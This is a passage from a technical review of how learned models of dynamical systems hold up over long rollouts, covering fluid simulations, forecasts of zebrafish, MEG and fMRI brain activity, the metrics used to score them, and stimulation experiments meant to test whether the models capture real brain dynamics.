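The second network learns to estimate noise levels from real pairs of consecutive states to which the program has added known amounts of noise. While the rollout stays close to real states, the estimates are low and the cleaning changes little. If the rollout drifts, the estimates rise, the added noise wipes out more of the error, and the network rebuilds the lost detail from what it has learned about real states. Earlier methods need someone to choose the noise levels in advance.

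Liu and colleagues ran this method on Kolmogorov flow for 15,000 steps from 20 starting points, and the energy spectrum stayed close to the true one. The fast network on its own was accurate at first but then drifted, and by step 30,000 of one test it had produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. A rival method, Thermalizer, preserved the spectrum about as well, but it pulls each state toward the long-run distribution without regard to the previous state. Liu and colleagues found that its flow changed less realistically over time than theirs did, so an accurate spectrum does not guarantee realistic changes from one state to the next.

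Liu and colleagues also ran a two-layer model of ocean and atmospheric currents for 20,000 steps from five starting points. Every other method failed with its published settings, though they accept that more tuning might make some of them work. Their own network from the Kolmogorov test also failed, so they had to use a more powerful one.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they judged long runs by looking at the spectra, because they know of no accepted measure for runs of this length. They also acknowledge that they tested the method only as a correction to a fast network, not as a simulator in its own right, because removing noise is slow.

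For a brain model, the second network learns what real states look like from recordings that usually come from many people. It might therefore treat an unusual but genuine state, such as grief in the first week of a bereavement, as an error and correct it. The rollout would then stay realistic but drift toward the average person.

### Starting points that the recording never reached

All these remedies keep a rollout close to the states in the training data. Many systems have several attractors, each with its own basin, the set of starting states that lead to it. Consider a variable that follows

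$$\dot x=x-x^3$$

The system $\dot{x} = x - x^3$ has stable resting points at $1$ and $-1$ and an unstable one at $0$. Anything that starts above 0 ends at 1, and anything that starts below 0 ends at $-1$. If every recording starts above 0, a flexible model could learn $x-x^3$ for positive $x$ and $-x$ for negative $x$, and it would have no error on those recordings, however long the rollout. But from a start at $-0.5$, the true system settles at $-1$, while the model moves up to 0, where the slightest upward push sends it on to 1. Longer training rollouts, added noise and matching statistics can't reveal the mistake, because the model and the true system behave identically wherever there are data.

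A model with the right form can avoid this. If someone knows that the rule is a cubic polynomial, data from the positive side alone determine all its coefficients, and therefore the resting point at $-1$. In 2024 Göring, Hess and other members of Durstewitz's group proved that flexible models without suitable built-in structure generally cannot learn a system's behavior in basins that the data do not cover. They found the same failure in tests of the main methods for reconstructing dynamics. Physics provides some of the structure for a fluid or a neuron, but nobody has an equation for how a person's priorities change.

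Franck and Li avoided the problem with their model neuron. They used its equations to find which settings make it fire regularly, which make it rest until something excites it, and which give it two possible stable states. They trained one network on regular firing and another on the resting neuron, and checked that each training set lay entirely inside one regime. The regular-firing network also worked outside the range of its training settings, with errors of a few percent, except when they changed how strongly voltage spreads between neighboring points. This shows that a model can extrapolate to new settings within one kind of behavior. Neither network covers the regime with two stable states, so the results don't show whether a network trained in one basin would find the other.

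The check required knowing the system's equations. A researcher who has only a brain recording can't work out how many basins of attraction the brain's dynamics have, or whether the volunteer's brain activity visited more than one of them during the session.

### What simulated systems leave out

The systems in these tests are simpler than brains, even when they are similar in size. A frame of Kolmogorov flow has 65,536 grid points, close to the 71,721 neurons in the zebrafish recording. However, one equation governs every grid point, so each frame contains thousands of examples of the same rule. Neurons differ in their connections and chemistry, so most of the examples for learning a neuron's behavior must come from that neuron's own activity.

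Researchers can also usually observe the whole state of these systems. Yang and Xue's second test is an exception because it used a two-dimensional slice of a three-dimensional channel flow, and the fluid outside the slice affects what happens in it. Errors in the rate of forgetting were larger on this test. The best MeLISA version was wrong by 14 percent, compared with 7 percent on Kolmogorov flow, and the smallest was wrong by 48 percent, no better than a standard network. Any brain recording leaves out much more of the system than this slice did.

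Esmail and colleagues found a similar limit in their simulated earthquakes. An earthquake sends out a fast wave and a slower, stronger one. Rollouts were good when the model was given the record up to about the arrival of the slower wave, and much worse when it was given less. This is probably because the early record does not yet determine what the stronger wave will look like, and training on the model's own predictions does not supply that information.

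For values, the most important limitation is that the rules of these systems do not change. The force that stirs Kolmogorov flow is constant, and Liu and colleagues analyze only systems with a fixed long-run distribution, which people do not have. None of these experiments includes a variable that takes much longer to return to its usual level than the training data last, as a person's priorities would in an hour of brain recording. Researchers could test this case by simulating a network of neurons with one slow variable whose memory lasts a simulated year, training a model on a simulated hour, and running both for ten simulated years. They would know the slow variable's true value at every step.

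## Long-run tests on recorded brain activity

Nobody knows the equations of a living brain, so researchers test a rollout by withholding the end of a recording and comparing it with what the model generates. The longest of these tests last five minutes. They cover zebrafish, mice and people, and in some the model still receives the film the volunteer watched as input during the rollout.

### Forecasts of single neurons

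The ZAPBench models forecast about 29 seconds of zebrafish activity directly from recorded frames. POCO (Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) forecasts a block of calcium frames in the same way, combining a simple forecaster for single neurons with a network that takes in the whole population. Errors cannot compound in these forecasts because the models do not use their own predictions as input, but the forecasts still show how quickly a brain's present state stops helping to predict its future.

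Researchers usually compare such a model with a simple rule, for example repeating the last recorded frame or always predicting a neuron's average. The choice of rule affects how the model's advantage seems to change with the horizon. Let $V$ be the variance of a neuron's activity and $\rho$ the correlation between its activity now and at the time of the forecast. The best linear forecast from the neuron's present activity has a squared error of $V(1-\rho^2)$. Predicting the average gives an error of $V$, and repeating the last frame gives $2V(1-\rho)$. The fractions by which the forecast reduces these two errors are

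$$\text{against the average: }\rho^2,\qquad\text{against the repeated frame: }\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

| Horizon | Correlation $\rho$ | Error reduction against the average | Error reduction against the repeated frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 | 81% | 5% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| Long | 0.1 | 1% | 45% |

A forecast can therefore beat the repeated-frame baseline by a growing margin while losing nearly all its information about the animal's current state. At long horizons, the more useful comparison is with an average, ideally the average response to the same stimulus.

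Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues ran their zebrafish model on its own predictions. The model uses a form of sparse attention that relates neurons to one another and moments to one another in separate operations, because relating every neuron at every moment to every other would take too much computation. On one fish held out of training, they report that the mean absolute error in spike probability was below 0.02 and that error grew less than proportionally with rollout length.

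Whether an error of 0.02 is good depends on how often the neurons spike. A model that always predicts zero has a mean absolute error equal to the average spike probability. If that average is 0.01, or about one spike every 33 seconds at three steps a second, the zero model has half the error of the reported limit without having learned anything about the brain. If the average is 0.1, an error of 0.02 is a good result, because it is a fifth of the zero model's error. The error at the few moments when a neuron becomes active would be more informative, as would the zero model's error on the same fish.

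Sublinear growth is also a weak result on its own. The model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the error has to level off eventually, however far the rollout strays from the recording. The error of the zero model doesn't grow with rollout length. The test used only one held-out fish, so it can't show how much the result varies between animals.

Results are less encouraging for electrode recordings, which contain individual spikes. *SpikeProphecy* (2026) compares seven forecasting models on recordings from mice that Steinmetz and colleagues published in 2019. In a representative session, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity of single neurons fell steeply for all seven models, and for some of the deep networks it was near 0 after about 10 steps of rollout. The correlation lasted longest for a model with spiking units, but after 20 steps it was only about 0.07, which means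 the predictions explained about half a percent of the variance. The suggested reason it lasted longer is that a model that outputs spikes cannot amplify small continuous errors as easily as one that outputs firing rates.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that these models are bad simulators. Single spikes are so sensitive to disturbance that even a nearly perfect model would soon fail to predict which neuron fires when, so comparing the statistics of simulated and recorded activity is a fairer test.

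### Four minutes of generated MEG

Csaky made that comparison in the longest of these tests without outside input. The model trained on two collections of MEG recordings and was tested on a third, MOUS, with different people and equipment. For each of 146 recordings, the model received the first 61.44 seconds and generated the next 235.52 seconds, about 94,000 tokens. The volunteers were listening in 41 of the recordings, reading in 34, and resting in 71. The model received no information about what they heard or read.

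Csaky defines the out-of-envelope rate as the share of generated runs that fall outside the middle 90 percent of real recordings. Most generated windows stayed within the real range, but drift built up gradually over the four minutes.

A perfect model would have a rate of 10 percent, because a tenth of real recordings lie outside the range by definition. A model that generated the same average-looking signal for everyone would have a rate of zero. A low rate therefore needs a second check; Csaky also compared the spread of the generated runs with that of the real ones. The range comes from many people, so a run could also drift from one person's typical activity to another's without leaving it.

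The swap controls address that gap. The prompt swap, described earlier, compares the matched run with one generated from another session's context. Another control compares the matched run with real activity from that other session. For each control, the table gives the typical difference between the two in distance from the real continuation, measured on the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of regions varies together. A positive number means the matched run was closer.

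| Task | Sessions | Lead over a run from another session's context | Lead over real activity from another session | Lead over a run from another session's context, with 30 seconds of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 41 | 0.130 | 0.097 | 0.087 |
| Reading | 34 | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.050 |
| Rest | 71 | 0.088 | 0.098 | 0.086 |

With the longer context, all of these leads were statistically significant, although for reading the lead over real activity was only barely so. The generated runs were closer to the true continuation than real activity from another session was, so the output does more than resemble brain activity in general. Halving the context weakened the effect. For reading, the lead in frequency content fell from 0.027 to 0.009 and was no longer significant.

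These figures probably overstate how much of the session is preserved at the end of the run. Each distance covers everything generated up to that point, so the value at 235 seconds includes the first minute, when the model's window still contained recorded activity. The lead shrank as the runs got longer even on this cumulative measure, so it is probably smaller in the last minute alone than the cumulative figure suggests. A direct test would compare only the last minute of each run.

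A version that jointly predicted all four tokens for a given moment and stream trained faster, but its long rollouts degenerated early. Less random sampling generally made rollouts worse. Gradually lengthening the context to as much as 160 seconds during training did not improve them.

### Film-driven forecasts of human fMRI

Most fMRI tests are stimulus-driven rollouts, in which the film continues while the model predicts. Yin and colleagues tested BrainVista on three collections of recordings, including one of 30 people who were scanned every two seconds while watching short clips of human actions. The table compares BrainVista with ridge regression, a simple linear method that receives the same inputs. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded patterns across the cortex at each moment, averaged over the rollout.

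| Length of rollout | BrainVista | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (2 seconds) | 0.621 | 0.553 |
| 10 steps (20 seconds) | 0.339 | 0.268 |
| 20 steps (40 seconds) | 0.295 | 0.233 |

The later scores understate the decline because they average over all the steps so far. If the 10-step and 20-step figures cover the same starting points, BrainVista's average over steps 11 to 20 was about 0.25.

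Yin and colleagues also provide some of the clearest evidence of compounding error in a brain model. Using recordings of four people watching films and television, they compared their network, which keeps errors in predicted brain activity out of its representation of the film, with one that doesn't. Blocking these errors improved the score by 0.008 at one step, 0.023 at five, 0.040 at ten and 0.067 at twenty. The benefit is almost absent when the input is real and grows as the model's own output replaces it, which is expected if errors compound. The researchers caution that the pattern does not directly establish the mechanism.

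On the same recordings, the 20-step score was 0.139 with the film alone, 0.176 with past brain activity alone, and 0.209 with both. Shifting the film in time so that it no longer matched the brain activity lowered the score from 0.209 to 0.179, so the film helps only when the two are aligned.

*NeuroWorld* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the horizon to 100 steps, or 149 seconds, starting from a single recorded frame. The model compresses each frame of fMRI into a smaller internal state and learns to predict the next state from earlier ones and the film. It doesn't have to reconstruct the frame at this stage, so it needn't use capacity on unpredictable noise. A separate network then learns to turn the rolled-out states back into brain activity.

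| Length of rollout | Correlation per region over time | Correct segment among the top 10 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps (30 seconds) | 0.276 | 85% |
| 50 steps (75 seconds) | 0.247 | 67% |
| 100 steps (149 seconds) | 0.241 | 65% |

Dong and colleagues describe this rollout as stable well beyond the 20 steps used in training. The correlation barely falls between 50 and 100 steps, but the film alone could explain that. A model that predicted typical brain activity from the film, with no remaining influence from the starting frame, would keep a constant correlation for as long as the film ran.

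In a control experiment with the right starting frame but the wrong film, the 20-step correlation was 0.114, compared with 0.276 for the right film. When the model predicted only one step ahead from true history, the correlation was 0.539. About half of the one-step accuracy was lost within 30 seconds of rollout, and much of what remained depended on the film. Versions of TRIBE and MIRAGE, two models that predict brain activity from the film, scored 0.254 at 20 steps. The comparison at longer horizons covers only NeuroWorld, so it can't show whether the starting frame still helps after two minutes.

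### How long the starting state matters

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *State of Mind*, designed their tests to separate the film's contribution from that of the person's own brain state. They used recordings of four people who watched the series *Friends* and four feature films. They trained on 46.6 hours per person and tested on almost 20 more. Their forecasting score is the share of variance explained over the next 40 steps, about a minute:

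$$\text{Forecast}=1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert x_t-\hat x_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert x_t-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

Here $x_t$ is the recorded activity, $\hat x_t$ the prediction and $\bar x$ the average over the recording. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, predicting the average scores 0, and any forecast worse than the average scores below 0.

A further score, called State, uses two films that each person saw twice. Wei and colleagues subtract the brain activity of one viewing from that of the other, and do the same for the predictions. If $d_t$ is the recorded difference and $\hat d_t$ the predicted one, then

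$$\text{State}=1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert d_t-\hat d_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert d_t\rVert^2}$$

A model that looks only at the film makes the same prediction for both viewings, so $\hat d_t=0$ and its score is exactly 0.

Their own model, Spectator, condenses the last three minutes of brain activity into an internal state $s_t$, with one part for the last few seconds and another for slower changes. The state then evolves by a linear rule, in which $a_t$ stands for the recent film and $M$, $W_a$ and $b$ are fixed after training:

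$$\hat s_{t+1}=M\hat s_t+W_a a_{t+1}+b$$

Applying the rule $k$ times gives

$$\hat s_{t+k}=M^k s_t+\sum_{j=1}^{k}M^{k-j}\big(W_a a_{t+j}+b\big)$$

The term $M^k s_t$ is what remains of the person's starting state, and the sum is the effect of the film (with the constant $b$). Every forecast splits exactly into these parts. This is impossible for a Transformer, the type of network used in BrainVista and NeuroWorld. The table compares the models after three minutes of recorded history. "Updating" is the forecasting score when the model receives four new scans during the minute.

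| Model | Forecast | State | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectator | 16.0% | 5.5% | 20.3% |
| Separate linear regression for each step ahead | 11.6% | 2.6% | 12.7% |
| NeuroWorld | 8.3% | 0.4% | 13.4% |
| BrainVista | 6.6% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| MIRAGE (film only) | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |

MIRAGE doesn't take the person's brain activity as input, yet it forecast that activity better than NeuroWorld and BrainVista in the tests by Wei and colleagues. Dong and colleagues ranked the models differently, but they had altered MIRAGE so that it couldn't use later parts of the film, while Wei and colleagues used the released version. Wei and colleagues also had to rebuild NeuroWorld from its description because its code was not public. The ranking is therefore unsettled, but a high forecasting score doesn't show that a model is tracking the individual.

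Even Spectator explains little of the difference between one viewing and another. Its State score was 18.6 percent over the first 7.5 seconds and 6.5 percent from then until 30 seconds. The score averaged 5.5 percent over the whole minute, so it must have averaged only about 1.5 percent over the last 30 seconds. Part of the difference between viewings is scanner noise, which no model can predict, so the best possible score is below 100 percent by an unknown amount.

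Wei and colleagues then extended the rollouts to five minutes without retraining. Spectator outperformed a film-only version of itself throughout, by 6.6 percentage points in the first minute, 1.4 in the second, 1.1 in the third and 1.0 from the third to the fifth. The starting state accounted for 38 percent of the variance of the forecast in the first minute and under 1 percent after the third, but the forecast captured only a small part of the recorded brain activity.

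They also replaced both the encoder and the linear rule with Transformers. The resulting model scored lower than the film-only version after 67 seconds. After 143 seconds its score fell below zero, meaning that predicting the average would have been more accurate. They had trained it on 60-second rollouts, so it lost its advantage soon after passing its training length. The timing could be a coincidence, because they report only one such model at this length. Training Spectator on rollouts twice as long did not improve its one-minute forecasts.

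The matrix $M$ explains Spectator's steadiness. Repeated multiplication by $M$ shrinks a pattern if its eigenvalue (the factor by which one step scales that pattern) has a size below 1. All 2,048 of Spectator's eigenvalues do, and the largest is 0.9951. At 1.49 seconds a step, this slowest pattern decays by a factor of $e$ in

$$\frac{1.49}{-\ln 0.9951}\approx 303\text{ seconds}$$

or about five minutes. Spectator could therefore run for a year without blowing up, provided somebody kept supplying a film. But after one hour, less than a hundred-thousandth of even the slowest part of the starting state would remain. It achieves stability by forgetting, which is the trade-off that the perturbation bound for Markov chains describes. A year-long run would be a response to a year of film by a brain with a five-minute memory.

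### What the model retains about a person

Wei and colleagues tested what the starting state contains by swapping it for others. Both kinds of swap gave worse forecasts than using no state. On the films that people saw twice, Spectator's forecasting score was 13.7 percent with the right state, 7.4 percent with none, and 4.5 percent with the same person's state at the same moment of the other viewing. Across all test films, the score was 16.0 percent with the right state, 9.4 percent with none, and 6.7 percent with another person's state at the same moment of the film.

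If the internal state mainly held lasting traits, the state from the other viewing would have been a good substitute, so it evidently holds fluctuations specific to the moment. Lasting differences between people could still be in the readout, the set of weights that turns the state into brain activity, because Wei and colleagues fitted a separate readout for each of the four people. Their results on a second collection, from the Human Connectome Project, suggest that these differences matter little for the score. For people who were not in the model's training data, a shared readout gave a forecasting score of 7.28 percent, and adding 15 minutes of each person's own data raised it to only 7.67 percent.

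So a model can do well on this test with almost no information that distinguishes one person from another. Patterns averaged over 1,000 regions may contain little of that information, or forecasting the next minute of brain activity while someone watches a film may not require it. In either case, the scores give no reason to expect that a long rollout would preserve what is distinctive about a particular person's brain activity.

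More data would probably improve the forecasts, but at a declining rate. Spectator's forecasting score rose from 11.5 percent with 4.7 hours of training recordings per person to 13.8 percent with 11.7 hours, 15.2 percent with 23.3 hours and 16.0 percent with 46.6 hours.

### Re-anchoring within a minute

The Updating score is the most direct measurement so far of how much re-anchoring helps a brain model. At steps 8, 16, 24 and 32 of the 40-step rollout, about every 12 seconds, Spectator makes its prediction and then receives the real scan. It fills the gaps between scans with its own forecasts, recalculates its internal state and continues the rollout. This raises the share of variance explained from 16.0 to 20.3 percent.

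The benefit is large at first but fades quickly. When Wei and colleagues supplied only two scans, each improved the prediction for the next step by 26.7 points on average, but 4.5 seconds after the last scan the gain was 2.5 points. With 16 scans, the gain at that point was 7.2 points, because repeated measurements also improve the slower part of the state.

Scanning at every step would turn the rollout into a series of one-step predictions. Spectator explains 42.7 percent of the variance one step ahead, so that is roughly the limit for re-anchoring this model. The remaining variance comes from scanner noise, unpredictable brain activity and whatever the model has failed to learn. The model's score fell to 1.2 percent when it received another person's scans from the same film, both before and during the rollout.

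Longer runs need frequent measurements because the model quickly loses its starting state. A scan once an hour would improve predictions for the first few minutes, but the rest of the hour would depend on the film. Re-anchoring could correct a longer-lasting state, such as a mood, only if the model had a variable that could hold the correction, and Spectator's slowest variable lasts about five minutes.

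Preparing the data makes such variables harder to learn. Dong and colleagues filtered their new recordings of 20 people to remove fluctuations slower than 0.009 cycles per second, or about one cycle every 111 seconds. Csaky removed MEG fluctuations slower than one cycle per second and rescaled each session to a standard level and spread. Filters like these remove instrument drift, but also slow changes in the baseline of brain activity. A mood could still show up as a change in the strength of a rhythm or in how regions vary together, but no longer as a gradual shift in level.

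### Comparing the metrics

An accurate forecast and a realistic simulation are different things, and the metrics can favor one at the expense of the other. Suppose a rollout has a correlation of $\rho$ with the recording, and its fluctuations are $k$ times as large. The share of variance explained is then

$$2\rho k-k^2$$

With $\rho=0.25$, which is close to NeuroWorld's correlation in the longer runs, the best value of $k$ is also 0.25, and the rollout explains about 6 percent of the variance. If its fluctuations were as large as those of a real brain ($k=1$), the score would be $-50$ percent. A rollout with realistic fluctuations therefore scores badly unless their timing is also right, and training a model to maximize this score flattens its output. For a well-calibrated forecast, the variance of the output equals the variance it explains. Spectator's forecasts would then have about 16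 percent of the real signal's variance, which is far too little for a simulated brain. Correlation, by contrast, ignores the size of the fluctuations, so it can stay steady while they grow or shrink.

Identification scores count how often the true segment of a recording is among the ten that best match a forecast, so they depend on the number of candidate segments. Yin and colleagues used 200 candidates for their film and television recordings, so guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time. Wei and colleagues used about 19,300, so guessing would succeed 0.05 percent of the time. In both studies, all the candidates come from the same person, so a high score shows that the forecast matches the right moment, but not that it is specific to that person.

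The table relates the metrics to the four standards for stable operation set out earlier: bounded and active output, realistic activity, preservation of the individual, and preservation of values.

| Metric | What a good score shows | Standard it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error in spike probability | Predictions are close on average, which is easy if neurons rarely fire | Bounded output only |
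| Correlation with the recording | Activity rises and falls at the right times, perhaps because of the film | None directly |
| Identification among candidate segments | The forecast fits its own moment better than other moments | None directly |
| Share of variance explained | Timing and size are both right, and a negative value reveals drift | Bounded output |
| State score on repeated films | The model tracks how one viewing differed from another | The individual, but only for the moment |
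| Out-of-envelope rate, with a check on spread | Rhythms and correlations stay within the normal human range | Bounded output and realistic activity |
| Prompt swap | Output resembles its own session more than another | The individual, mixed with the day and the scanner |

The longest tests of whether models keep producing realistic activity without outside input have been in MEG, and none of these runs comes close to an hour, let alone a year.

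| Test | Longest run | Runs of this length in an hour | Runs of this length in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectator, with film | 5 minutes | 12 | about 105,000 |
| Csaky's MEG model, no outside input | 3.9 minutes | 15 | about 134,000 |
| NeuroWorld, with film | 2.5 minutes | 24 | about 212,000 |
| BrainVista, with film | 40 seconds | 90 | about 788,000 |
| ZAPBench, direct forecasts | 29 seconds | 123 | about 1.1 million |

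The number of runs matters as well as their length. Csaky's 146 runs add up to about 9.6 hours of generated activity. If none of them had broken down, and the chance of a breakdown stayed constant over time, a standard rule would put the 95 percent upper limit on the breakdown rate at 3 divided by the time observed, or about one every 3.2 hours. The model would then have at least a 73 percent chance of lasting an hour, but the test would not show that it could last a day. Showing a better-than-even chance of lasting a year would take about 38,000 hours of generated activity without a breakdown. Assuming a constant rate is also optimistic, because Csaky saw drift accumulate, and a run that has drifted may be more likely to fail.

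None of the metrics measures values, and better metrics on the same recordings would not change that. A volunteer who lies in a scanner watching *Friends* makes almost no choices, so the recording contains little evidence of what the person would give up to get something else. A model could forecast the recording perfectly and still make different decisions from the volunteer when it had to choose.

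## Tests with interventions and with a body in the loop

Experimenters in these tests showed films or moving patterns but otherwise mostly left the brains undisturbed. More hours of such recording would improve the models but leave some questions about the dynamics unanswered. Stimulating neurons and recording the response can answer some of these.

### What undisturbed recordings leave open

Suppose a person has a panic attack about once a month. An hour of recording at a random time has roughly a 0.14 percent chance of containing the start of one, whereas a faithful one-year rollout should contain about 12. A long rollout therefore reaches rare states that the recording missed, even if the model makes no errors. A model that makes errors also reaches states that the person never would.

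Undisturbed recordings also say little about how a brain responds to a push from outside. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, illustrate this with a one-variable system:

$$dx=\big[-(a x^3-c x-d)+b\,u\big]\,dt+\sigma\,dW$$

The state $x$ behaves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, pushed around by random noise $\sigma\,dW$. The parameters $a$, $c$ and $d$ determine the landscape's shape, and $b$ determines how strongly the outside input $u$ tilts it. When $u=0$, $b$ drops out of the equation, so two systems that differ only in $b$ have statistically identical activity, and undisturbed recordings of any length cannot distinguish them.

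Recordings can also leave the direction of influence between brain areas ambiguous. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) describes two areas, A and B, that are always active together or quiet together. Recordings of their overall activity can look the same whether A drives B without receiving anything back or each drives the other. Switching off B distinguishes the two cases, because A changes only if it receives signals from B. If a model has learned a connection from B to A that the brain lacks, its errors in B will spread to A during a rollout.

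### Perturbational validity in a simulated system

García Alanis and colleagues call a model perturbationally valid if it can adapt to a new individual from little data and then give the right probabilities for future activity, given the present state and an input the experimenter controls. In September 2026 they reported a test of this idea on simulated systems that follow the equation above but differ in $b$ and in the shape of their valleys.

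They trained two identical neural networks on 60 systems, one on undisturbed runs and the other on runs of the same length with random pulses of input. For each of 20 new systems, they then froze the network and adjusted only three numbers that describe the individual system, using between 2 and 100 examples. Each example contained a state, an input and the exact rate of change. For comparison, they fitted a cubic equation of the correct form to the same examples, without any earlier training. Every true system has two valleys, so the table shows how many of the 20 reconstructions lost one.

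| Examples from the new system | Cubic equation | Network trained on undisturbed runs | Network trained on runs with pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The cubic equation matched the pulse-trained network once it had about eight examples, but nobody knows the correct form of equation for a brain. In one system examined more closely, the network trained on undisturbed runs gave almost the same predictions whatever the input. It still predicted that a strong pulse would push the system into the other valley, but too late, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether the switch happened. The pulse-trained network got the timing almost exactly right, but its simulated runs varied less than the real ones.

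The first network fails to respond to input partly because it was trained only with zero input. A further experiment is more informative because it separates two benefits of pulses, which push the system into rarely visited states and also provide data on how input changes the motion. García Alanis and colleagues trained networks on each benefit alone and on both. The table gives the average errors over five repetitions, with two examples from each new system.

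| Training data | Error in the response to input | Error in the undisturbed landscape |
|---|---|---|
| States reached under pulses, with the input set to zero | 3.12 | 1.48 |
| Ordinary states, with varied input | 1.61 | 1.22 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.29 |

A rollout without a body or outside stimulation depends mainly on the system's undisturbed dynamics, and neither benefit alone was enough for such rollouts. Visiting rare states probably helped little because about half of the examples from each new system came from periods with input, which this network had not learned to interpret.

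The simulation leaves out most of what makes brains hard to model. It has one variable, which the network observes directly, and García Alanis and colleagues supply the exact rate of change and the size of the noise. They present the size of the advantage as support for a way of testing models, not as an estimate for real recordings. The negative result applies more readily to real recordings, because extra dimensions and measurement noise cannot restore information about $b$ that undisturbed data lack. The remedy is harder to scale up. On a line, every path between the valleys crosses the same barrier, so a few pulses cover it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a practical number of pulses would cover few of the many routes.

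### Predicting the response of real neurons

Undisturbed brain activity contains some information about the effects of stimulation. In *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2023) inferred from an alert monkey's resting activity which neurons influence which. From this alone they could predict how a small current at one site would affect the recorded neurons. This is probably possible because neurons constantly influence one another, so their normal activity contains information about the connections between them. Normal activity cannot show how a brain behaves far outside its usual range.

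Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, built stimulation into the model itself. Their model explains the recording through a few hidden variables $x$:

$$x_{t+1}=m_t\odot g(x_t)+Bu_t+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $g$ is the learned dynamics, $B$ determines which hidden variables the stimulation $u_t$ reaches, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $m_t$ is 0 for each variable that the stimulation hits and 1 for the others, so a stimulated variable no longer depends on its own past. Without stimulation, different mixtures of hidden variables can explain the recording equally well. Tolle and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, varied stimulation removes this ambiguity except for the variables' order, scale and zero point. Their result holds only for states that the training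 runs visited.

Tolle and colleagues tested short rollouts that began from activity before the stimulation. In recordings from the same monkey as the 2023 study, with 685 stimulated trials, the model predicted the response better than a version with linear dynamics. They also used recordings from one person with epilepsy, who had electrodes inside the skull and received single pulses at 50 sites. At a site withheld from training, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, compared with 0.37 for the linear version. They describe this result as a proof of concept because it is based on ten trials and the withheld site was 3.5 millimeters from a site in the training data.

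In simulations of a system with two stable states, the same model recovered the hidden dynamics almost perfectly with about 600 pulses, but at close to chance level with none. Varying the strength of the pulses helped more than varying their timing. The model reconstructed its recordings almost perfectly even when it got the hidden dynamics wrong, but its rollout accuracy closely tracked how well it had recovered those dynamics.

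Sourmpis and colleagues compared a generic network with one that had biological constraints, using recordings from mice that had learned to lick for water after a touch to a whisker. Each network had 1,500 neurons, matched to recorded cells in six brain areas, and was trained only on trials in which no area was inactivated. The researchers then switched off one area at a time in each network and compared the change in licking with that of real mice when experimenters inactivated the same area with light. The generic network fitted the undisturbed trials better, but its average error in predicting the change in lick probability was 21 percentage points, compared with 16 for the constrained network. In simulated circuits with known wiring, the error was 48.5 points for the generic network and 7 for the constrained one. The two constraints that helped most were that each neuron either excites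 or inhibits all its targets, and that inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area.

Other results favor built-in structure. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit, then pushed each model into an extreme state. A model without structural constraints oscillated in ways the true circuit did not. A model given the circuit's connections but not their strengths closely followed the true recovery. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) used the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how currents through a neuron's membrane produce spikes. Once fitted to single-electrode responses, the equations predicted responses to three electrodes at once with an accuracy of 0.906. A neural network trained on multi-electrode responses from other cells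 reached 0.859.

Even training on driven data does not guarantee that a model learns the right dynamics. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) examined models trained on current and voltage and found that recovering a neuron's hidden states does not show that the model has the right dynamics. All these tests also cover only brief responses, so a model could pass them and still simulate a mood that returns to normal three times too fast.

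### Stimulation as a substitute for the expert's answers

To query a brain as DAgger queries its expert, researchers would push the brain's activity toward a state that the rollout reached, record what happened next and retrain the model on the recording. Reaching that state is the hard part. *Technical Development of Two-Photon Optogenetic Stimulation* (2025) reviews the most precise tool, holographic stimulation. Experimenters make neurons sensitive to light, then split a laser beam into one spot per chosen neuron and move each spot in a spiral over the cell body. The experiments in the review mostly target excitatory cells in the upper layers of mouse cortex. In some of these experiments, activating selected groups of cells changed how mice behaved in visual tasks.

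Stimulation can set only a small part of the brain's state. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so even stimulating 1,000 would control only 1 in 70,000 of them. The experimenter also has to know the target state, and *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that the hidden dynamics reconstructed from a very sparse sample of neurons can differ greatly from the true ones. But neurons act in groups, so stimulating a few well-chosen cells may move the brain's state along the directions that matter most.

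*Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (2024) presents a method for choosing the stimulation patterns that should teach a model most about the main patterns of activity in mouse motor cortex. The researchers tested it on a simulator and by selecting among trials they had already recorded, so it has not yet chosen patterns for a living animal in real time. It also picks patterns for the information they offer, whereas DAgger would collect data from the states that the model's rollouts reach.

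Stimulation that misses its target state is still useful, because the brain's response from the state it did reach is a valid training example. Stimulation can therefore widen the range of states covered by the brain's demonstrations, much as deliberate exploration does in robotics, even if it cannot be used to test one particular state.

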